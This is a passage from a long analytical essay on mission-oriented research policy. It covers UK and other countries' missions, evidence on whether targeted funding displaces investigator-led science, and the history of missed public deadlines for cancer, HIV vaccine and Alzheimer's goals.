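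Mazzucato welcomed the return of missions but objected to making growth one of them, arguing that growth results from investment in solving particular problems. This is a fair criticism by her own criteria, since growth has no end point and gives researchers no specific problem to work on. She was also disappointed that the 2025 industrial strategy went back to choosing sectors, eight of them, although its clean energy plan did follow a mission.

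Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) lists Burnham's priorities as the cost of living, more power for the regions and social care funding. These only partly overlap with Starmer's missions. Burnham also spread responsibility for technology policy across several departments, which will probably make it harder to run any research mission that needs all of them.

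The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, judged in October that Starmer's reforms had not lived up to expectations (*Performance Tracker 2026*, 2026). Burnham has turned to taskforces, and the institute expects him to face an "uphill battle" against scepticism about them (*A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*). He now has a ten-year plan too, but the institute warned this month that it "needs delivery architecture" (*Andy Burnham's 10-year plan*), meaning a way to make departments act on it, which Starmer's boards and milestones were meant to provide.

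Six prime ministers have held office since May 2018, so a British mission with a fifteen-year deadline has to last through several leaders who did not choose it and will get no credit for it.

### Germany, the Netherlands and Japan

Germany adopted twelve missions in its *High-Tech Strategy 2025* in 2018. They ranged from fighting cancer to making battery cells in Germany and improving life in every part of the country. Researchers at Fraunhofer ISI, which studied the missions for the government, found that they varied greatly in kind and that many grouped together work the ministries were already doing. A new government replaced the twelve with six broader missions in 2023. The next government moved from missions to technologies, much as Britain went back to sectors, and its 2025 "High-Tech Agenda" concentrates on six, including AI, quantum computing and fusion.

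Dutch policy has been steadier than Britain's. In 2019 the Dutch government adopted 25 missions, one of which was very similar to Britain's: by 2040, everyone should live at least five more years in good health, and the health gap between rich and poor should shrink by 30 per cent. The policy, called the *Mission-driven Top Sectors and Innovation Policy*, grew out of an older one that supported nine "top sectors". Matthijs Janssen of Utrecht University reviewed its first year and found that it relied heavily on the older policy's organisations and funding schemes.

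That may have slowed the Dutch missions, since companies in an established sector have little reason to support research that would replace their products. But it probably also helped the missions last. Ministries, companies and research bodies sign agreements every four years on what each will contribute, including one for 2024 to 2027. If a minister leaves, the other signatories still have commitments to one another. The agreements are not evidence that health in the Netherlands has improved, and it is too early to expect such evidence.

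Japan's Moonshot programme, which began in 2020, is closer to a research mission than any of these. Engineers could test one of its goals, to build a large quantum computer that corrects its own errors by 2050, but nobody could test another, to free people from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time" by the same year. Each goal has a director who selects projects and can change or stop them, and Larrue uses the programme as his example of a portfolio strategy. Outside reviewers assess the work every few years, which matters more than the deadline because hardly anyone now in charge will still be there in 2050 to answer for it.

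### What the OECD found across countries

In a study for the OECD, Larrue compared twenty mission programmes and the national policies of four countries. Every programme built on existing schemes. Governments had either adjusted one scheme or coordinated several from outside, usually by adding a layer of management.

Building a mission on existing work isn't necessarily a fault. Operation Warp Speed would have failed without older research, and a government that ignored its existing laboratories would waste a lot of money. But the mission should change what people do. One way to check would be to compare the projects a ministry funded in the year before the mission with those it funded afterwards. If it stopped, started or altered very few, the mission did little more than relabel existing work.

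At their best, missions connect stages of work that different agencies normally fund separately. Larrue's examples include Pilot-E in Norway, in which three public agencies combine their support for clean energy technology. One pays mostly for research, another helps companies develop products, and the third supports early use. A company building an electric ferry can therefore plan from research through to early use, instead of finishing one grant without knowing whether it will get the next. British companies in the Challenge Fund lacked this continuity. Pilot-E is also quite modest, because it deals with one well-defined problem at a time and only three agencies have to agree.

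Larger missions have more trouble. Most of the organisations that promote them are science and technology bodies, which can pay for research but cannot change a tax or a building code. Larrue also found that almost all missions mix social and economic aims. Britain, for example, tried both to improve older people's health and to export products for them. Nearly all of the few evaluations he found used methods designed for ordinary programmes. Missions cost extra to run because of their boards and coordinators, but there was too little evidence to say how much, or whether the coordination was worth it. The British fund is now an exception on evaluation, at least for its effects on companies.

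Setting the right level of ambition is also difficult. According to the OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies*, a goal that is too easy adds little to ordinary policy and attracts opportunists, while one that is too hard becomes an "empty shell" because the people who could contribute stay away. The goal of five extra healthy years looks too hard, at least with the money and powers British officials had.

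The OECD also advises governments to ask, before they start, whether support for dealing with a problem extends beyond one party or political cycle. Britain's ageing mission would have passed this test easily. The Conservatives and Labour both said in their manifestos that they wanted people to live healthy lives for longer, but in government neither gave anyone the budget or the legal duty to achieve this.

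## Whether targeted programmes displace investigator-led science

Keir Starmer's missions had too little research money attached to displace much other science, but bigger programmes might. In 1974, biologists accused the War on Cancer of taking money from basic research, and others later feared that the genome project would do the same. A targeted programme can also reduce other research even if no one cuts a grant.

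Suppose a government announces a $1 billion dementia mission. Other research could then suffer in four ways:

- The government pays for the mission by giving less to other grants.
- Scientists who would have studied Parkinson's disease or sleep turn to dementia instead.
- Laboratories compete for the same few dementia specialists, so costs rise faster than the amount of research.
- Dementia research narrows to the approach the funder prefers, and rival approaches lose support.

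Each of these needs different evidence. For example, a budget table would show the cuts, but not that a sleep researcher had changed subject.

### Cuts to other grants

The fullest record of the growth in targeted calls is *A thirty-year trend of increasing clinical orientation*, in which Busse, Tucker and colleagues at the NIH (2025) examined 2.2 million applications and awards from 1986 to 2017. The R01, the agency's standard grant for a single laboratory's project, is mostly investigator-initiated. R01 applications less than doubled over the period, while the number of targeted calls using other kinds of grant rose more than twentyfold. R01s became a smaller share of NIH awards, and NIH-funded papers became more clinical. Almost all of this clinical shift came from targeted calls that used other kinds of grant.

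The apparent shift from investigator-initiated to targeted research was modest as a share of awards. From the early 2000s, R01s and other grants had similar success rates, so the distribution of money largely reflected what scientists applied for. At most a third of the targeted calls had money set aside. The rest only invited applications on a topic, which then competed with all other applications. *Analysis of the health economics portfolio* reports that 36 per cent of NIH awards outside health economics answered a targeted call between 2010 and 2020, but the share of the budget the NIH reserved for particular topics must have been much smaller.

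The NIH has continued to retreat from narrow calls and had issued only 14 by mid-March 2026, according to Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos*. The NIH and the National Science Foundation were awarding about three-quarters of their usual number of grants, whereas the number of non-targeted grants might have risen if targeted calls had been crowding them out. This is a poor test of crowding out because the government had meanwhile frozen or cancelled thousands of grants, but it does show that money taken from targeted research need not go to investigator-initiated research.

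### The price of a change of topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) provides the best evidence on what it takes to get scientists to change what they work on. It studies the NIH's requests for applications, which are targeted calls with money set aside. Some begin with Congress. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, for example, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call about dangerous microbes. Others come from NIH staff who look for areas where the agency has no active grants. These are often areas that scientists have avoided, so the calls are a fairly demanding test of whether money can change what people work on.

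To measure how far each call was from each scientist's existing work, Myers used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine developed to suggest related articles. It compares the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers and gives more weight to rare topics. Repeated mentions of dengue fever in both documents therefore produce a high similarity score, whereas mentions of cells barely raise it.

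Myers then paired roughly 140,000 potential applicants with the calls they could have entered, for a total of about 20 million pairs. Scientists applied in about one pair in 1,800. He estimated how much the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer, controlling for how many rivals each scientist could expect. Without that control, he would have underestimated how much money attracts applicants, because well-funded calls also draw more competitors.

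Similarity to a call mattered far more than money. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers converted the two effects into a switching cost, which is the money or lost quality it takes to move a scientist to a new topic. Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding (funding adjusted for the chance that the application fails) to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. Myers illustrates how small this change is with a group that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, again in rhesus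 monkeys.

An earlier version of the paper put the difference at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract mentions only "a substantial amount of funding", so the dollar figure is best treated as rough. The switching cost may also include things other than distance, such as laboratory equipment, a single piece of which can cost more than $100,000. If scientists dislike the topics of the calls for reasons unrelated to distance, the money has to make up for that too.

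Winners of targeted NIH grants received about 9 per cent more in their first year than winners of open grants in similar areas, or about 22 per cent more when Myers compared grants of both kinds held by the same scientists. The agency could pay far less than four times as much because most applicants' research was already close to the topic.

Myers also found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset, because more productive scientists apply for it. This conclusion changed from the 2018 version, which put the costs and benefits of the two kinds of research at about the same level. One of his tests supports the idea that the difference lies in who applies. In his simpler estimates, winning a targeted grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by 16 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for an open grant, though the gap could have been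 due to chance. Once he allowed for differences between applicants and their projects, and compared grants within the same competitions, both figures were about 7 per cent.

This is good for the manager of a targeted programme but less good for science as a whole. Productive researchers who work on a targeted call have less time for the projects they would have proposed themselves. Myers compares the two kinds of grant but does not count the projects that the winners gave up.

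### The pivot penalty

A scientist who accepts the money may also do worse work on the new topic. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues measured this "pivot penalty" in *Nature* in 2025, using about 26 million scientific papers, as well as patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals the same author had cited before. Scores ranged from zero for an identical mix to one for a completely different mix.

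Papers with the smallest pivots had about a 7 per cent chance of being among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with about 2 per cent for papers with the largest pivots. The gap appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

An alternative explanation is that scientists change subject when their work is already going badly. To test this, the team studied researchers who had built on a paper that was later retracted, which gave them a reason to move that had little to do with their own ability. These researchers also suffered a penalty when they moved. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but thought the paper had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals in place of fields and suggested that the timing of rewards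 might explain part of the result.

The point about benefits matters most for missions. If nine scientists who move into a neglected field write forgettable papers and the tenth solves its main problem, the average result will be poor, but the move will still have been worthwhile. A funder can't count on such a success, though. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) also warns that shifts caused by targeted funding could lead to less influential research, and it cites an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people who already work on it.

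### Whether scientists follow the money

Scientists find it hard to change fields, so targeted calls should draw few of them out of other fields. Studies that track what scientists publish after a grant only partly support this prediction.

Two studies find that targeted funding shifts what researchers work on. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared American scientists who won energy grants with similar scientists who did not. The winners' research moved towards the topic of the grant, and the effect was largest at ARPA-E, which seeks out newcomers to clean energy. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with grants on topics the funder had chosen changed their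 research interests more than those who had proposed their own topics, but both groups tended to drift back after their grants ended.

In Norway and Switzerland, by contrast, the Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence that targeted grants changed scientists' work more, or more suddenly, than open ones. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant concentrated on its topic, but the scientists' work as a whole changed gradually, and about as much as under open grants.

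RoRI compared targeted grants with open ones, as did Madsen and Nielsen, so their results do conflict, though differences between programmes may explain why. RoRI found that funders use the word "targeted" for schemes with very different designs and aims, and a loosely worded call might let almost all researchers continue their existing work. The American result is less of a contradiction, because most of its comparison group had won no grant, and part of the movement it found might be the effect of having money for a project.

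*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) compared scientists in Sweden who applied to targeted calls with similar scientists who did not. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call, but unsuccessful applicants moved at about the same rate as successful ones. Writing a proposal may have committed them to the new subject. If so, a call that funds one applicant in ten could redirect ten research groups for each one it funds, and would displace much more research than it pays for. But the applicants may already have been moving towards the topic before the call, and Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have ruled this out.

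Scientists can also describe old work in new terms. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) found that strategic programmes in the EU and the United States changed the descriptions of funded projects more than they changed the papers that followed. Some of this difference may not be due to relabelling, since research often changes course. Almost all of the 21 biomedical researchers Coburn interviewed for *Why researchers change direction* mentioned luck. One compared funders to trains, which can only reach the planned destination, and jeeps, which can explore. If a sleep laboratory adds the word "dementia" to its next proposal and continues as before, the programme has neither displaced the laboratory's research nor added any on dementia.

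### What happened to other research during Covid

The pandemic redirected more scientists, more quickly, than any planned mission has. Massimo Riccaboni and Luca Verginer compared Covid-related topics with unrelated ones in 3.6 million life-science papers. They reported in 2022 that output had risen about 6.5 times on the Covid-related topics and fallen by 10 to 12 per cent on the others. Publications from clinical trials on unrelated topics fell by about a quarter. Some of Coburn's interviewees described institutions moving malaria researchers onto Covid at short notice.

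Much of the fall in non-Covid research would have happened without any Covid research. Universities closed laboratories, hospitals stopped recruiting patients for trials, and many scientists were looking after children. Journals also hurried Covid papers through review, which may have delayed others. The figures therefore combine displacement with damage from the pandemic, and nobody has separated the two convincingly.

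Papers may also be the wrong thing to count, because most of those published in 2020 described research begun earlier. Jian Gao and colleagues, including Myers, surveyed American and European scientists instead. By January 2021 their working hours had largely recovered, but they had started fewer new projects than in an ordinary year, and the drop was clearest among those not working on Covid. Any resulting loss of papers would have shown up years later, when few people would have connected it with 2020.

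Hill and colleagues found that Covid papers attracted far more citations than other work, which gave almost every researcher a reason to write one. Among Covid papers, however, those whose authors had moved furthest from their previous subjects were cited less. A virologist who turned from influenza to the coronavirus probably produced something useful, but a specialist in an unrelated field who wrote one Covid paper may have done so instead of writing a better paper on their own subject.

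### Too much money for too few scientists

If scientists rarely change topic, a funder that doubles its spending on dementia will mostly offer more money to researchers already working on it. The difficulty of changing topic protects other fields from losing people, but it also makes research costs more likely to rise.

The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that when government research spending rises quickly, much of the money becomes higher salaries. Most research spending goes on pay, and training a scientist takes years, so employers compete for roughly the same number of people.

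A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose all spending goes on researchers, so that it equals pay, w, times the amount of work, L. Suppose also that the elasticity of supply is 0.25, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in pay brings forth about 0.25 per cent more work. Then L is proportional to w^0.25 and spending to w^1.25, so pay is proportional to spending^0.8 and work to spending^0.2. If the government raises spending by 50 per cent, pay rises by about 38 per cent (1.5^0.8 ≈ 1.38) and the amount of research work by about 8 per cent (1.5^0.2 ≈ 1.08).

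The same numbers show how this displaces other work. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers earning $100,000 each. A targeted programme employs 500 of them, and investigator-initiated grants with a fixed budget of $50 million pay for the other 500. The government doubles the programme's budget to $100 million, so total spending rises by half and pay rises to about $138,000. The programme can now afford 723 researchers, but the other grants can pay for only 361. The programme reports 223 more researchers, but 139 of them came from the other grants, whose budget did not change.

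Goolsbee found in American pay data that federal research spending had raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they counted higher pay as more research.

The elasticity of 0.25 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the elasticity were 2, as it might be over ten or fifteen years, the same increase in spending would raise pay by about 14 per cent and the amount of work by about 31 per cent. University pay also tends to respond more slowly than industry pay, and a laboratory can spend extra money on students or machines. Dugoua (2025) points out in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists* that many models of energy policy still assume a fixed total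 number of researchers. She is testing that assumption by comparing the Department of Energy's research funding with the number of doctoral dissertations on energy technology since 1980. A government could help by paying for doctorates several years before a mission needs the graduates, but few political timetables allow for that.

Output can lag behind funding for reasons other than rising pay. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, which followed very successful researchers, found that a 10 per cent increase in a scientist's total funding was associated with about 3.3 per cent more papers and a fall of about 1.1 per cent in their average quality. The most likely explanation is that a professor with a fifth grant has less time for each. This is a reason to spread a mission's money across more laboratories, but a field with few specialists may not have enough good ones.

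### When a field narrows

A targeted programme might also weaken research on its own topic by favouring one approach. The American cancer virus programme did this when it put far more into viruses than into cancer-causing chemicals. Several of the best studies suggest that ordinary grants narrow research too, although critics of targeted research often assume that such grants leave scientists much freer.

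In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding leading American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds individual scientists for at least five years, lets them change direction and is forgiving at the first review. NIH grants typically last three to five years, fund a specified project and are harder to renew after a disappointing start. The economists compared 73 scientists appointed by Howard Hughes with similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on the NIH. The Howard Hughes group produced about twice as many papers in the top 1 per cent by citations, but also more papers that hardly anyone cited. They were also more likely to change the direction of their research.

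Both groups chose their own topics, so the study doesn't compare targeted and investigator-initiated research. It does suggest that a scientist with an ordinary NIH grant is less free than defenders of investigator-initiated research often imply. Myers and Tham are more cautious in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), because Howard Hughes grants are also larger, which makes it hard to tell which feature matters. They asked American professors how they would use hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Realistic changes of 15 to 30 per cent altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. The grants were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that part of the Howard Hughes result comes from the unusual people the institute picks.

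Peer review can narrow a field too. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined more than 100,000 NIH grants that came up for renewal between 1980 and 2015. Scientists who had taken risks, including those who had moved away from their earlier work, were less likely to have their grants renewed. A targeted call can sometimes correct this. A former director of the National Institute of Mental Health said his institute used such calls partly to fund risky science that might do badly in ordinary peer review.

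A programme that backs only one theory would still be worse, because it can shift a lot of money at once. Something like this may be happening more gradually in Denmark, where funding has become more concentrated on particular people and topics. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen) describes positive feedback loops for biomedical scientists in well-funded areas and negative ones for those in poorly funded areas. As a case study, it can show how these loops work but not how common they are.

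A grant's stated topic also predicts its benefits poorly. In 2019 Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat traced NIH grants to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies. At the NIH, panels organised by scientific subject score applications, but institutes organised largely by disease fund them from separate budgets. Two equally good proposals can therefore get different decisions because one institute has more money that year. The team used these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million in an area led to two or three more patents. About half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. Later studies that Coburn cites also found that research in one area led to advances in another more than half of the time.

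This result supports arguments both for and against targeted programmes. If half the benefits of dementia research go to other diseases, a dementia mission does less harm to progress against those diseases than its budget suggests. But the funder also has less control over the outcome than "targeted" implies. Most of the grants in the study were investigator-initiated, so a tightly managed mission might produce fewer benefits for other diseases.

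### Comparing the two kinds of grant directly

Funders could answer much of this question by comparing what their targeted and open grants produce, but hardly any have. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) says there is little evidence on the relative benefits of the two.

The most direct comparison comes from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which funds both commissioned and researcher-led medical trials. The institute often specifies the patients, treatment and outcome to measure in commissioned trials, while scientists propose the question in researcher-led ones. Hammond and Hay (2025), in *Quality and costs of commissioned vs. researcher-led NIHR research*, compared 30 commissioned and 52 researcher-led trials that finished in 2017 or 2018.

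| Average for each group | Commissioned | Researcher-led |
|---|---|---|
| Impact factor of the journal with the main results | 40.8 | 111.2 |
| Citations relative to similar papers (1 is average) | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| Total award | £1.43 million | £1.35 million |
| Cost per participant | £11,271 | £4,425 |

Only the difference in journals is clearly too large to be due to chance. The averages for citations and cost per participant differ a lot, but they come from small and very uneven groups of trials.

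Hammond and Hay suspected that commissioned research would do worse, because scientists who want the money may not tell a funder that its question is badly designed. Their results fit that suspicion, but they could also arise because the institute commissions trials on questions that researchers have neglected, and editors of leading journals may be less interested in the answers. A trial showing that the health service should stop paying for a useless treatment for incontinence might save a great deal of money yet never appear in one of those journals. A better test would check how often each kind of trial changed what doctors did.

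Evidence from American engineering also favours open funding on academic measures. According to *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022), Brent Goldfarb found in 2008 that engineers with continuing support from mission agencies such as NASA produced fewer academic publications. NASA may still have got what it wanted, since it was paying for work it could use. Myers's results suggest the opposite, because targeted calls attracted the productive scientists in his data. But the NIH calls he studied mostly paid for ordinary academic research on a chosen topic, so they are a poor guide to contracts or commissioned trials.

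### The research that nobody did

Nearly all of these studies follow scientists who applied for funding or published, but displacement also affects people who did neither. If a biologist decides not to propose a study of sleep because of a dementia mission, no database records the proposal and nobody can judge how good it would have been.

Rejected applications are the nearest substitute. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study he wrote with Azoulay, Li and Sampat, which instead examined funded grants that a smaller agency would probably have turned down. They ranked the grants the NIH made between 1980 and 2007 by peer review score and took the bottom 40 per cent. They then looked for links between those grants and drugs approved since 2000. More than half of the drugs had at least one link, usually because a patent cited a paper that one of the grants had supported.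 Many of those drugs would surely have existed anyway, since a patent may cite a paper that contributed very little. But the result suggests that the grants a funder would cut first are not worthless.

A government starting a mission could use the same method in advance by recording the best investigator-initiated proposals it turns down in the mission's first years and tracking what becomes of the applicants and their ideas. Where a call attracts more good applications than it can fund, officials could choose among them by lottery and follow the winners and losers for ten years. If the funder also followed similar scientists who never applied, this would deal with the main doubt about the Swedish study of whether losing applicants change direction because of the call.

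The evidence suggests that a modest targeted programme does little harm to other science, because most scientists stay near their old subjects and many return to them when the money ends. A large and sudden programme in a field with few specialists is much more likely to raise costs and draw people away from other grants. The size of these losses is uncertain, because the budget effect depends on what a legislature would otherwise have done with the money, and the narrowing effect depends on ideas that researchers may never have proposed. Even a well-designed funding lottery would not capture the effect on students who chose dementia research because the mission created jobs, and who would otherwise have spent their careers in another field.

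## Public deadlines and the cost of missing them

A public deadline sets a date for judging a mission. Apollo met its deadline, but its engineers already understood the physics. American officials and campaigners have also set dates for conquering cancer, testing an AIDS vaccine and preventing Alzheimer's disease, before anyone knew how to do these things. They missed every deadline, and the people who set them rarely faced consequences.

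### A cure by the bicentennial

In December 1969, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, a group of Mary Lasker's allies, ran an advertisement asking President Nixon, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" The committee quoted Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, who thought the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into reaching the Moon. By the committee's own count, drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer, so meeting the deadline would have required finding drug cures for about 196 more in six and a half years.

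Congress voted unanimously in 1970 for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976, according to *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971), a briefing for members. Nixon was more careful in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), giving no date and warning of "a waiting period of unknown and possibly anguishing duration". Even the panel behind the National Cancer Act privately expected less than the word "conquest" suggested, according to *Mission Possible*, a history by the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre.

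Rettig thought the Moon landing was a poor comparison for cancer but a great help to the campaigners. Scientists who objected had to argue that money would not produce a cure, which raised the question of whether it would produce any progress at all.

In January 1975 Frank Rauscher, the director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), published a progress report citing earlier diagnoses and longer survival. The Cancer History Project's *A document in perspective* reprints it with comments by Otis Brawley, an oncologist, who explains that such reports were meant to maintain momentum and public support. Rauscher praised a programme to screen up to 270,000 women a year for breast cancer. Brawley considers it an example of science applied too fast, because many of the doctors reading the X-rays and biopsies lacked the training. A pathologist later reviewed 506 of the smallest tumours the programme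 had found and decided that 66 were not cancer. Almost all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually by removal of the breast and the muscle beneath it.

This hurry harmed the women, though nobody has shown that the 1976 date caused it. The NCI was not penalized for missing the date. Its budget had more than tripled in five years and kept rising, to about $1 billion in 1980, though more slowly than prices. No official had to explain why there was no cure by the bicentennial, because none had personally promised one.

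### An end to suffering and death by 2015

In February 2003, a year after becoming director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), Andrew von Eschenbach made a personal promise to its advisory board that the institute would eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The board members said almost nothing then, but by June they were asking questions, and The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003) printed them. Ralph Freedman, a cancer specialist, wanted some realism so that patients would not lose confidence. Susan Love, a breast surgeon, asked what would allow von Eschenbach to say, "We did it." He replied that the institute still had to develop the measures. He preferred to "get ready", "fire" and then "steer", so there would be no written plan either.

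His main argument was that knowledge of cancer was growing exponentially. He compared it to a penny that doubles every day for a month, and put cancer research at about day 20. The penny is worth about $5,200 on day 20 and $5.4 million on day 30, so by this reasoning nearly all the progress was still to come. He had promised to end cancer deaths, but the death rate was falling by only about 1 per cent a year, which would have made it 11 per cent lower by 2015.

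Larry Norton, another board member, made the better argument that childhood leukaemia, Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer had all quickly gone from usually fatal to usually curable once doctors had the right drugs. This was a good reason to hope for sudden progress against some cancers, but no reason to expect it against all of them within twelve years.

In 2005 Senator Arlen Specter, who was having chemotherapy himself, asked how much money it would take to reach the goal by 2010 instead of 2015. In May von Eschenbach said that, in his opinion, an extra $600 million a year would be enough. The written answer in July was more cautious. The estimated five-year cost had risen from $3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the goal "may not be fully achievable by 2010" (Goldberg, 2005, *Money Would Speed Progress, NCI Says, But Backs Off Meeting 2015 Goal*).

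The July document also showed that von Eschenbach intended to measure progress by five-year survival. About 65 per cent of patients were surviving that long, and he suggested that raising this to 90 per cent by 2010 could save another 850,000 lives. The doctors Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and Gilbert Welch preferred death rates, as John Bailar had, because finding more cancers can raise survival even if no fewer people die. Between 1950 and the 1990s, five-year survival with prostate cancer rose from 40 to 94 per cent, but the death rate did not fall. Stomach cancer had the largest fall in deaths, but its survival rate rose only from 12 to 19 per cent.

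An institute could reach a five-year survival rate of 90 per cent without saving anyone. Suppose 100 people have cancer and 65 survive for five years. A new screening test then finds 250 more people with tumours that would never have harmed them. All 250 survive, so the survival rate rises to 315 out of 350, or 90 per cent, even though the same 35 people die.

The 2015 deadline did little for the National Cancer Institute's budget. *The Nation's Investment in Cancer Research*, the institute's budget request for 2005, put the goal at the front. Goldberg (2005) reports in *House Report Offers Encouragement, But Little Else, For NCI's 2015 Plan* that the House of Representatives commended the goal but gave the institute one of its lowest raises in recent history. Budgets were tight across the NIH, so the goal probably didn't cause the low raise.

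The goal may have reduced funding for other cancer researchers. The Cancer Letter reported that the cut-off for standard investigator-initiated grants went from the 20th percentile in 2004 to the 11th in 2006, as von Eschenbach set money aside for new fields such as nanotechnology. The flat budget caused most of the drop, but his choices added to it. The goal also embarrassed some of the institute's own allies. In The Cancer Letter's *Scientists, advocates voice objections to von Eschenbach's conflicts, 2015* (2005), John Mendelsohn, who ran a large cancer centre in Texas, described how the directors of the cancer centres planned a blueprint that would be "honest".

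Von Eschenbach's career did not suffer. He became acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, in 2005 and its permanent head in 2006. In March 2006 the NCI finally published a strategic plan, with 50 steps towards the goal. By May, von Eschenbach had stopped mentioning 2015 in his FDA speeches, according to *Alliteration And Prayer Were His Tools For Making Progress Possible For People* (Goldberg, 2006).

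About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015. In a 2016 interview, MedPage Today's *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure*, von Eschenbach called the promise the biggest mistake of his life. He still thought the idea was right but blamed the way he had presented it: "I screwed it up." He said people had not understood that he meant controlling cancer rather than curing it.

This explanation is hard to accept because Senator Specter had checked what he meant. In May 2005 he told Specter that by 2015 nobody diagnosed with cancer would suffer or die from it. When Specter asked whether he meant going from two survivors in three to all three, he answered, "Yes, sir."

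Von Eschenbach also recalled telling a group of leading scientists, some of them Nobel laureates, that he didn't need to know how an airliner flies across the Atlantic, only how to stop it from landing in Paris. He said his five-year-old grandson could do that with a few tools. A doctor's job is harder because the treatment has to stop the tumour without killing the patient, which usually requires knowing a good deal about how the tumour differs from the rest of the body.

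### An AIDS vaccine in two years

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. In *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a paper for the press, officials wrote that a vaccine should be ready for clinical testing within two years. The Associated Press reported the forecast as two or three years.

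The forecast soon became more ambitious in the retelling. NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* reported that scientists might develop a vaccine within two years, and the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* records Heckler's hope that they could produce one by then. Starting to test a vaccine is much easier than developing one that works. Daniel Zagury, a French immunologist, began testing a candidate on himself and a few volunteers in late 1986, and the first American trial started in 1987. The written forecast of when testing would begin was off by about a year. The version most people remember was about having a vaccine, and more than forty years later there is still no licensed HIV vaccine.

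Heckler later recalled that Robert Gallo, whose laboratory had identified the virus, told her to expect a vaccine in two years. Scientists did not yet know how the virus behaved. HIV mutates very quickly and hides its genes inside the body's cells. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers had no successful immune response to copy, unlike with polio or measles.

Nobody lost a budget or a job over the forecast. Spending on AIDS research rose steeply because the epidemic was growing, and Heckler left the health department in 1985 for other reasons. The forecast may have damaged public trust, but many gay men already distrusted the government for responding slowly, and it would be difficult to separate the effect of the forecast from that earlier distrust.

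Meanwhile, other research achieved much of what people had wanted from a vaccine. From 1996, drug combinations made HIV manageable for most people who could get them. In 2025 American regulators approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevented nearly all infections in its main trials. A programme that could succeed only by producing a vaccine could not have counted either advance as its own success.

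### Alzheimer's disease by 2025

President Obama signed the National Alzheimer's Project Act in January 2011. The act required a national plan, and the planning project was to expire at the end of 2025. The first plan, published in 2012, included a goal to "prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025". The deadline seems to have been based more on the project's expiry date than on any estimate of how long the research would take.

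Campaigners used the date well. In 2014 Congress told the NIH to send it a yearly estimate of what reaching the goal would cost, without the usual editing by the White House. NIH spending on Alzheimer's disease rose from about $450 million in 2011 to close to $4 billion in 2024, though the later figure also covers related dementias. An ageing population and an effective lobby would have raised the budget anyway, but the yearly estimates must have made it harder for Congress to refuse. Scientists also met every few years to agree on milestones, the kind of coordination that supporters of deadlines hope for.

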